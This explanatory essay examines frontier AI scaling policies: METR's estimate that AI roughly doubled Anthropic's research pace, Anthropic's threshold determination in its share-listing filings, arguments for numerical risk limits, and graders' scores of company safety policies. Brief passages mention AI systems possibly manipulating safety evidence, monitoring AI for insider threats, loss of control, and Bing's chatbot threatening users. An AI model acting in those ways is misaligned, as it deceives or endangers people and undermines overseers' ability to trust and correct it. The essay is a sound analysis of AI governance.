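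Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

The evidence that METR could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

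Anthropic's unreleased models made a large difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that someone looking only at released models could see a single leap when the Mythos models arrived and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) He thought the recent internal models ruled out that interpretation and raised the estimate from about 1.7, Anthropic's figure in an earlier safety document, to about 1.9. Without METR's access, outsiders would have had much weaker evidence that Anthropic was near the threshold.

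METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled and AI was responsible for four-fifths of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic's definition requires only that automation be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, so AI need not have doubled the pace by itself. On these grounds, Cotra thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

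### Other explanations for the faster pace

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, offered a rival explanation after METR's study came out. OpenAI's scores on the public version of the index had begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before they answer. Nobody credited that change to AI assistants, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores showed a similar change in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

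METR partly agreed, since it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. The acceleration fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which also fits the rival explanation, because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow and its apparent acceleration a return to the industry's normal pace. METR also suggested that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the lower figure would be misleading. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, as Cotra noted.

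Another possibility is a one-time jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with several other trend lines and found that the data fit quite well if the Mythos models brought a sudden improvement, after which scores rose 1.63 times as fast as before. If so, whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on how one reads "double the rate of progress". The policy defines it as two years' worth of progress in a single year, so the jump would count towards the total for the year it happened in, and 1.63 times the earlier rate might then be enough. But a one-time jump gives little reason to expect even greater acceleration, which the policy also requires. METR thought the newest internal models made a lasting change more likely than a jump alone.

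Even people who accepted METR's data could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed, because Anthropic's definition does not specify which baseline to use, how to treat a jump, or how to estimate AI's contribution to the change.

### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

Anthropic answered the question itself within days of METR's study, in documents for its stock-market listing. The first was its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it amended twice in the following fifteen days. It published a system card, or safety report, for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the day before the second amendment.

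| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the definition, and had failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | It did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
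| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected |

In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reported the wording of the first amendment, which cited internal estimates and expectations for future models. Zinner compared all the versions and found that the last one also dropped Anthropic's earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

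The system card and the final filing can both be true, although they look contradictory. In the system card, Anthropic judged that one model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. In the filing, it described where it expected its research to go, and the words "observe or expect" allow it to declare the threshold met on that expectation alone. Zinner gives a good reason for allowing this. Benchmark scores show how fast a company was working when it built its current models, so if Anthropic waited for the scores to prove that it had sped up, it would be making safety decisions about research it had already done.

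A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, though. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, and that further reports would follow.

The policy already lists some plans for a company that has crossed this threshold. Anthropic intends to complete ambitious research projects on security and to log all critical AI development, with AI systems searching the logs for threats from staff and from other AI systems. It will also test its models' dispositions systematically, publish its findings, and have at least one outside expert review them. The policy makes much more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. For example, a developer should be able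 to argue that even a malicious chief executive could not use its systems to help cause a catastrophe. It should also be suspicious of its own safety evidence, since AI systems may have produced much of it and might have manipulated it.

The determination may not trigger the full outside review that the policy can require once a model has crossed this threshold, because Anthropic declared that the company had met the threshold, but not that any particular model had. Anthropic could therefore argue that none of its existing models needs such a review, although outsiders would most want one when progress is expected to double.

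### Whether the number helped

Critics of loose thresholds can fairly say that using a number didn't remove the company's discretion. In August, Anthropic could describe an acceleration by a factor of almost two as less than two, and in November it could declare the threshold met while doubting that its newest model had met it. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that AI was speeding up its research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, as Brinsa recounts. If Anthropic's staff can't measure the acceleration with all the data they have, a more precise definition won't help them.

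But the number let METR show that Anthropic had been less than forthcoming. If the company had written in August that its research was "not yet dramatically faster", METR could only have disagreed. Because Anthropic had written "less than a factor of 2", METR could calculate 1.97 and tell readers how much the phrase had left out. The number also gave commentators a common question to argue about and made the November determination hard to present as a mere change of tone, so a developer that wanted to avoid embarrassment would not have chosen this kind of definition.

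The policy deserves only some of the credit for this disclosure. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic invited METR in for the eleven-week study while it was preparing to sell shares. The policy didn't require the invitation. The determination appeared in a prospectus, where American law can make a company liable to investors for leaving out important risks. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that stayed private might have reached the same conclusion without disclosing it.

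METR's independence also had limits. In the spring, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. For the November work, METR controlled its methods and conclusions and could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions that mattered. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the process, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked the person's work.

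Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bottlenecks could stop the acceleration from compounding, and Anthropic based its determination on the forecasts. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. The published benchmark analysis is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the pace, so a reader who believes Anthropic has doubled its pace is mostly trusting METR and Anthropic.

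Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. This is a serious safety argument, because the best evidence that a company has found ways to speed up AI research may be a description of those ways, and publishing it could spread the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. The argument is also convenient for a company with trade secrets, and McCandlish openly called the details commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz, who would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for the study, suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Legislators could read it in confidence and, unlike METR, would have the power to act on it.

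## No stated level of acceptable risk

Critics of scaling policies want developers to quantify the danger and say how much of it they will accept. The factor of two in Anthropic's threshold measures research progress, so even if METR and Anthropic had agreed on exactly how fast AI research was speeding up, they would not have known how likely the speed-up was to cause deaths.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

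A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a rule that a system must not increase, by more than a given number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

Suppose two companies have models equally good at biology. One guards its weights closely and sells access only to vetted laboratories, while the other lets anyone download them. Both models have crossed the same capability threshold, but the second company has created much more danger. The danger also depends on how many people want to commit mass murder and how well governments have prepared for an attack, which tests of the model can't measure.

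Critics say that only a risk threshold can show that safeguards are sufficient. A capability threshold helps a developer decide when to start adding safeguards, but to decide when it has added enough, the developer has to estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a limit. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI developers mostly use capabilities as a stand-in for risk. They think this makes safeguards harder to justify, because the developer no longer ties them to a concrete accident or attack.

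Regulators in some other industries set direct limits on harm. Koessler and colleagues note that under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

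### The case for a stated limit

Anyone who calls a risk acceptable is comparing it with the most risk they would accept. If a developer hasn't stated that limit, nobody else can check the comparison. The developer could also set the limit after seeing its own risk estimate, and Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight.

Critics cite two standards that say organisations should define how much risk they will accept. The Federation of American Scientists wanted developers to state their risk tolerance as a likelihood and a severity, in line with section Map 1.5 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Campos relied on ISO 31000, under which an organisation should set its risk tolerance and decide how to measure likelihood and how to account for several risks in combination.

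Neither standard is especially demanding. Koessler and colleagues noted that NIST gives little guidance on how to set or use a risk tolerance, and Campos reported that risk managers in other industries consider the ISO standards extremely weak. Campos would have accepted likelihoods given as ranges spanning orders of magnitude, and one of his sample limits was a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity.

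The claim that the policies state no limit is nearly right. In 2024 the federation found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly declared how much risk it would accept. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it attaches no probability, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored it 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance. Google DeepMind comes closer. Its cybersecurity threshold, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". This describes a risk, but DeepMind doesn't say how much expected harm it means.

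Anthropic's current policy calls for an argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. This could be called a risk threshold stated in words. Koessler and colleagues allow for such thresholds, though they seem to be very uncommon in regulation. But an outsider can't use this one to identify a breach, because "significantly" is as open to interpretation as "unlikely", the word Campos complained about.

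Developers can fairly say that they have done what they promised. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but the text allowed them to define those thresholds by capability, so a company can keep the promise without giving a probability.

A developer might also object that the acceptable amount of risk depends on the benefits, but it could still state a limit in advance and make it looser if it expects large benefits. Anthropic's Risk Reports roughly weigh the two case by case, since they must explain why a model's benefits justify its risks. According to Ziosi and colleagues, case-by-case weighing of costs and benefits is a poor method for this kind of problem because the uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to quantify.

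### The nuclear limit

Campos's main comparison was with nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. American utilities ask for one per 100,000, and the best current plants achieve about one per million. Regulators can use these numbers to reject a design, and engineers can use them to work out whether another backup pump is worth installing.

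The legal limit for nuclear reactors applies to core damage, a dangerous intermediate event that need not harm the public if the containment building holds. This is partly why the limit is tolerable. A country with 100 reactors that only just met it should expect one core-damage event per century, which would be far too often if each one killed thousands of people. The closest equivalent in AI might be a limit on the chance that somebody steals a model's weights. Koessler and colleagues think the likelihood of such events is usually easier to estimate than the number of deaths, but that it is harder to say how many such events are acceptable.

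### A worked example

Campos proposed that developers ask forecasters a chain of questions, starting with how likely a foreign government is to steal the model and continuing with what might happen next. The calculation below follows one such chain, using illustrative figures.

Suppose that thieves have a 10% chance of stealing a model's weights in a given year. If they succeed, there is a 5% chance that somebody uses the model in an attempt to make a biological weapon. If somebody does, there is a 1% chance that the attempt kills at least 1,000 people who would otherwise have lived. The annual risk is then:

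0.10 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000

If the developer had chosen a limit of one in 10,000 per year, the model would pass, because its estimated risk would be half the limit. But the last input is mostly guesswork, and a reasonable person could set it ten times higher or lower.

| Chance that an attempt causes mass death | Annual risk | Compared with a limit of one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
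| 0.1% | One in 200,000 | One-twentieth of the limit |
| 1% | One in 20,000 | Half the limit |
| 10% | One in 2,000 | Five times the limit |

The formula only multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold change in any one of them changes the answer tenfold. If the chance of misuse were equally uncertain, the answer could range from one in 200 to one in two million. A developer that wanted to release its model could easily find defensible inputs that would permit the release.

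The calculation is still useful despite this seemingly strong argument against the whole exercise. Suppose the developer accepts the most worrying row of the table and then improves its security until the annual chance of theft falls from 10% to 1%. The risk drops from one in 2,000 to one in 20,000, which is within the limit. The developer has learned roughly how much security it needs if the pessimists are right about the last step, without having to settle whether they are. It could not have learned this from a capability threshold, because improving security doesn't change how capable the model is.

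This example covers only theft. A real assessment would also have to include the risks from paying customers misusing the model and from the model acting on its own. A limit for one danger should be stricter than a limit for all of them together. American regulators of rocket launches, for instance, used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, then replaced these limits with a single limit of about 100 in a million for all three together.

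The multiplication also goes wrong if the estimators treat the steps as unrelated. A group that can steal from a well-defended AI company is probably better than most at the other steps too, so an estimate based on the average criminal would be too low. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models assume independent inputs, and that this is rarely justified. The number of pairs that might be related also grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten.

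### How low the limit should be

IAPS made the most specific proposal for limits. It drew on a survey of how often regulators in other industries tolerate accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. The most permissive limit was one such accident in 10,000 years, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive set in 1991 and later tightened tenfold. The strictest was one in ten billion years, for hazardous facilities in the Czech Republic. IAPS tentatively suggested that AI companies choose a figure in this range as the threshold for ASL-4, then the highest level in Anthropic's scheme, and set the threshold for ASL-3 a hundred times lower.

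By this standard, Anthropic's original policy was lax. One provisional sign that a model had reached ASL-4 was that AI had become the primary source of risk in a major area such as biological weapons. IAPS cited an estimate that, even without AI, the yearly chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people was already above 1%. A model would have had to match that risk to count as ASL-4, and 1% a year is a hundred times the most permissive limit in the survey.

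However, the strictest and loosest limits differ by a factor of a million, so copying other industries doesn't determine which limit to use. The hypothetical model in the worked example, at one in 20,000, would meet the old British limit but exceed the Czech one by a factor of 500,000. IAPS also meant its figures to apply before a company adds any safeguards. They therefore indicate when safeguards are needed but don't set a limit on the risk that may remain afterwards, although IAPS did want companies to keep reducing risk until it fell below a target set in advance.

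Campos asked "some forecasters and AI safety researchers around me" how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction, and reported answers of roughly 1% to 5% per year, given how poorly people could measure models' capabilities in 2023. Even 1% is a hundred times the loosest limit in the IAPS survey, and extinction would kill millions of times as many people as the events that limit covers.

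These estimates are very weak evidence. Campos didn't say how many people he asked, how he chose them or exactly what he asked them, and as a critic of AI companies he probably knows more worried researchers than relaxed ones. Events so far are also a weak test of the figures. Anthropic began applying ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and if the true risk had been 5% a year since then, humanity would still have had a more than 90% chance of surviving to December 2026.

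For a proper study, Campos wanted an independent body to choose a representative group of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts with no conflicts of interest, and to publish its method. He suggested sharing the most sensitive answers, such as the chance of a particular government stealing the weights, only with people who needed them.

### Objections to putting a number on the risk

The most obvious objection is that the risk is hard to estimate, because no AI system has yet killed thousands of people and so there is no accident record like the one airlines have. Koessler and colleagues call this difficulty the key argument against risk thresholds. Estimates have to come mainly from models and expert judgement, which are less reliable than data. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists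 and society's weak points.

Experts' estimates of the risk also differ very widely. Campos's acquaintances gave figures of a few per cent a year. The AI Futures Project, in a worked example that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) borrows, assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months if companies developed advanced AI at full speed. It assumed about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the Project's are judgements for a scenario and concern different systems from the ones Campos asked about. Still, someone who finds 40% plausible and someone who hopes to demonstrate a risk of one in 10,000 disagree about much more than the value of one input to a risk estimate.

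Disagreement on this scale defeats one purpose of having a threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making a risk threshold specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. A limit of one in 10,000 is specific, but evaluators whose estimates differ a hundredfold will often disagree about whether a model exceeds it. They would be more likely to agree about whether the model can complete a set task.

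A numerical threshold can also make risk estimates look more reliable than they are. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and that the calculation gives the result an "added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to break a danger into steps and have separate assessors estimate each one, so that no assessor can easily manipulate the overall estimate. Using separate assessors would help against deliberate bias, but they might be more likely to miss connections between the steps.

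Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, asks whether the policies measure anything reliably. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so a company infers it from evidence such as test results and then assigns the model a safety level. Like any measurement, this should be valid, meaning that the level reflects the real risk, and reliable, meaning that different evaluators would assign the same level. Kasirzadeh doubts that Anthropic's first policy met either requirement.

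Kasirzadeh also objects to the numbers that the policies did contain. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without rigorously justifying those amounts. Whoever picks such a number is deciding how to value human life, and could pick a high one to keep a product in a lower category. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to choose the limit, but a weaker reason for having no limit, since a developer that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk on everyone's behalf, even if it never wrote that level down.

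No major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI systems either, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which covers such systems in general. For some uses, such as emergency response, society has never agreed on a rate, so regulators would have to build a consensus before setting one.

A more technical objection is that a common way of assessing risk, multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity, may not work for extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that the severity of an existential catastrophe might appear infinite. Even a negligible probability would then make the product infinite, and every model would fail the assessment. The paper recommends the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company keeps adding protections until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate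 to its benefit.

A developer can avoid the infinity more simply by limiting the probability of extinction without multiplying it by anything. The British principle does not remove the need for a limit, because a company could do everything practicable and still leave a 5% chance of disaster. Many industries combine the two by setting a ceiling that no company may exceed, however much it costs to stay below it, and requiring companies below the ceiling to keep reducing the risk as far as is practicable.

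Koessler and colleagues conclude from this that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that limit to help choose its capability thresholds and safeguards, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. This seems right for now. Publishing the limit and explaining how the safeguards are supposed to meet it would also answer much of the critics' complaint, but the advice doesn't require a company to publish anything.

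### How nuclear engineers began

Campos responded to the lack of an accident record for AI by arguing that nuclear engineers once lacked one too. In the 1970s, serious nuclear accidents were too rare to show how often plants would fail, so industry and the public could each hold their own view of the danger. Engineers began to estimate the risk anyway, and Campos argued that an industry becomes more careful by practising estimating risk.

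The landmark Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was, according to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of two methods for breaking a disaster down into separate events. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards through each safety system that might stop it. The engineers assigned a probability to each event and combined them into an estimate for the disaster. The worked example above is a very small event tree.

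So a lack of disasters doesn't make estimation impossible. But the nuclear engineers knew what a reactor was made of and could list most of the ways it might fail. AI developers lack this advantage because a language model can do an enormous variety of things in settings its developer never imagined, and nobody fully understands how it reaches its decisions. Jackson and colleagues therefore consider the classic methods a poor fit for AI without significant changes. The nuclear precedent also shows only that engineers could produce early estimates, not that those estimates were accurate.

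### What AI risk models have achieved

Researchers have now tried to build such models for AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues, including Campos, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attempts an attack, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack, first without AI and then with it. They linked these estimates to AI models' scores on two hacking benchmarks, so that a higher score would produce a new damage estimate.

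The best AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage fell in the other two, espionage by top-tier state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attributed the drop partly to the possibility that clumsy AI tools could hinder experts, and partly to a quirk in how their estimators expressed uncertainty.

Most of those estimators were experts played by a language model. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, which alone required about 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the model play five different experts, and a human specialist looked over the answers for implausible ones.

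The team compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was only a third of the figure without AI, apparently after overlooking the starting value.

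Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They think the main benefit is that experts can find out precisely where they disagree, and the study succeeded in this. A reader who thinks the total is too high can look up the estimated number of attackers and dispute it, which is impossible if a developer has only called the risk low.

Anterola and colleagues went a step further in July 2026 and compared an estimate with a limit. They asked how much extra cybercrime the world would suffer if the public had access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. For each type of attack, they used the formula:

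expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

The increases added up to about $67.9 billion a year, compared with a reference level of $1 billion. To get below that level, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what open public access would give them. Critics had asked for this kind of target for safeguards.

The $67.9 billion estimate is uncertain, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose most of the inputs themselves. They assumed that existing cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, but the true figure could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion, and their result changes in proportion. They also left out the help that AI gives to defenders. The $1 billion level comes from a California law about single incidents, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other small crimes that would never amount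 to a single catastrophe. The researchers are therefore confident in only one conclusion, that unrestricted public access exceeds the $1 billion level even with the lowest estimate of existing cybercrime.

They didn't use the dollar estimate to set their proposed threshold either. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, and they say this rule would stand even if the harm figures changed. So the most ambitious attempt at a risk threshold for cyberattacks recommended a capability threshold, with the risk model as supporting evidence, much as Koessler and colleagues had advised two years earlier.

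For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to produce a numerical estimate. They divided an attack into six stages, from choosing a germ to avoiding detection. Existing tests mostly cover the early stages, where an attacker needs information. There are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with turning a germ into a weapon or spreading it, the stages that could have the worst consequences. Researchers would have to design those tests before estimating the biological risk, whereas better data on existing crime would improve the cyber estimate.

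## Other missing steps of standard risk management

Setting a limit on risk is the first of six steps that Campos took from established practice. In most hazardous industries, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, lists what could go wrong, and estimates how likely and severe each danger is. It then changes the project until the risk falls within the limit, monitors the risks while the project runs, and reports to the people affected. Campos complained that scaling policies left out core parts of this process. His criticism was more accurate in October 2023 than it would be now, but developers have improved some steps much more than others.

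| Step | Anthropic's and OpenAI's first policies, 2023 | Leading policies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits | Capability thresholds, with no probability of harm | Largely the same |
| Identify dangers | A short list; OpenAI also planned a search for new ones | Longer lists, but few methods for finding new dangers |
| Assess them | Tests for warning signs | Tests, accounts of how harm could happen, and written arguments about the remaining risk |
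| Treat them | Safeguards for each level, many still undefined | More detailed safeguards for present dangers, fewer fixed ones for future dangers |
| Monitor | Repeated capability tests | Repeated tests, plus monitoring of models in use |
| Report | Mostly after release | Anthropic's regular Risk Reports; test results for OpenAI's major releases |

### Tests only track known dangers

Campos liked capability tests but thought developers were using them for the wrong purpose. The tests can help monitor a risk, just as monthly blood pressure readings help a doctor monitor a patient's risk of stroke. Those readings are useful because researchers have already worked out how blood pressure affects the chance of a stroke. Without that research, the doctor wouldn't know how to act on them.

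If a developer's model correctly answers 70% of a set of questions about viruses, the developer learns little about how likely an attack is, or whether a score of 70% is much more dangerous than 60%. The developer might also be testing for the wrong thing. A model that can't guide a beginner through making a weapon might still help an experienced team with the one step the team can't manage. So the developer needs to assess the risk before choosing its tests and deciding which scores are worrying.

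The risk also depends on how people use the model. Campos gave the example of access to a coding terminal, the internet or other AI systems. Such access can make a model much more dangerous without changing its score on a written test.

Campos also wanted developers to treat small failures as warnings. He quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the Challenger disaster that damage to the space shuttle's seals on earlier flights had been a sign of danger, even though those flights had returned safely. Campos's example from AI was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users despite months of testing. Developers can easily overlook an incident like that if their policy responds only to capability scores.

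### How SaferAI would connect tests to limits

Campos's organisation, SaferAI, later proposed a way to connect the two in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The framework starts with a limit on harm, preferably set by a regulator. The developer then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator tracks the danger, for example through a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work, for example through the number of conversations per month in which users get around the model's restrictions.

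Each pair of indicators gives the developer a rule. In the paper's invented example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, must protect the model to "security level 3" to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% per year. A developer that can't reach that security level must stop development until it can.

Existing scaling policies have "if-then" rules, but developers rarely explain why a given safeguard is enough for a given capability. SaferAI proposes that experts work this out by breaking an attack into steps and estimating how much a model helps with each. For example, the experts might ask which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. The developer could then use the model's score on such tasks to help estimate how much it would contribute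 to real attacks.

The relationship between the limit, the capability and the safeguards can be written as:

remaining risk = risk without safeguards × (1 − share of risk removed by safeguards)

Suppose experts think a model scoring 60% would create a 4% annual risk without safeguards. To meet a 1% limit, the developer has to remove at least 75% of that risk. If a later model scores 80% and the experts put its risk at 8%, the developer has to remove at least 87.5%. A company whose best safeguards remove only 75% could release the first model but not the second.

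Campos and colleagues expect that developers would usually have to limit what their models can do, because they have few good safeguards against the worst dangers. The paper recommends doing most of the risk analysis before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to compromise.

The experts' estimates are the weakest part of the scheme. The paper acknowledges that current methods make it hard to connect test scores to real harm. Murray and colleagues later tried to do this for cyberattacks, but advised against relying on their exact numbers. For the most capable models, the scheme also requires positive evidence that a model able to cause a catastrophe won't do so. As of early 2025, nobody had found a method that gave strong guarantees of this for large language models.

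### How graders have scored the policies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI then used its scheme to score twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria. A policy received 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Phrases like "we may consider" earned lower marks than firm promises. Two researchers scored the policies first, two others reviewed the scores, and the team published its reasons for all 780.

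Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from the twelve policies would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best provisions |
|---|---|---|
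| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing and monitoring risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The governance scores are the hardest for developers to excuse, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without a scientific breakthrough, and other industries have had them for decades. The scores for risk analysis are easier to excuse. Even the best provisions scored only 39%, perhaps partly because nobody yet knows how to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well.

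Some of the lowest scores were for identifying unanticipated dangers, where nine of the twelve companies scored 0% and none scored above 10%. The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

A newer assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), was more positive. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. For their safety policies, the panel gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The four companies without a published policy got a D− (Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) or an F (DeepSeek and Mistral).

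The 34% score and the B− are hard to compare directly because the graders used different standards. SaferAI compared the policies with an ideal drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, while the institute's panellists decided for themselves how much weight to give each part of a policy. The two results are also not fully independent. The panel chose the grades, but the institute took its criteria for safety policies from SaferAI, and SaferAI shared its evidence.

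The institute also gives each company an overall score, and Anthropic had the highest at 2.66 out of 4.3. The score is a poor guide to the quality of a scaling policy because it depends on many other things, including whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire.

### How much the scores prove

SaferAI is not a neutral judge, since Campos made the original criticism, helped design the ideal, and helped grade companies against it. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, which came third, and disclosed this in the study. The study also has some careless references. To support the claim that companies respond to public assessment, it cites, among other works, a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian teenagers. The scores don't depend on that reference, but it is a reason to check the published explanations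 before trusting a particular score.

Developers can also object that SaferAI penalises policies for differing from those in other industries. A company that replaced numerical triggers with written arguments, for example, could lose marks even if its arguments were excellent. SaferAI describes its standard as aspirational and says low scores may be natural in such a young field.

This objection is weaker against the 54% figure, since every provision behind it already appears in some company's policy. But a company that doesn't expect to build a very dangerous model soon gives up little by making promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considered to be at the frontier.

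A policy can also differ from what the company does. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite having promised to share its test results. Anthropic published research in 2022 on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) with no fixed list of dangers to test for, but did not commit to this in the policy that SaferAI graded. SaferAI scored security from the companies' descriptions of it. Amazon got the highest score for protecting model weights partly because its description ran to nearly three pages and specified encryption standards, though its security may well be excellent.

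SaferAI's score for Anthropic is also out of date, because SaferAI graded version 2.2 of the policy, which predates Risk Reports. Those reports contain much of what Campos said was missing, and they are real risk assessments even without the probabilities he wanted. OpenAI also compiles reports on capabilities and safeguards, but mainly for its internal advisory group.

Given these allowances, the companies' scores should probably be somewhat higher. But the newest policies still do little to look for unknown dangers, and few companies have independent checks on their decisions.

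### Dangers that are not on the list

Campos pointed out that nuclear accidents have often surprised the people running the plants. The engineers at Chernobyl, for instance, had not thought the accident was possible. A company can't set a threshold for a danger it hasn't thought of.

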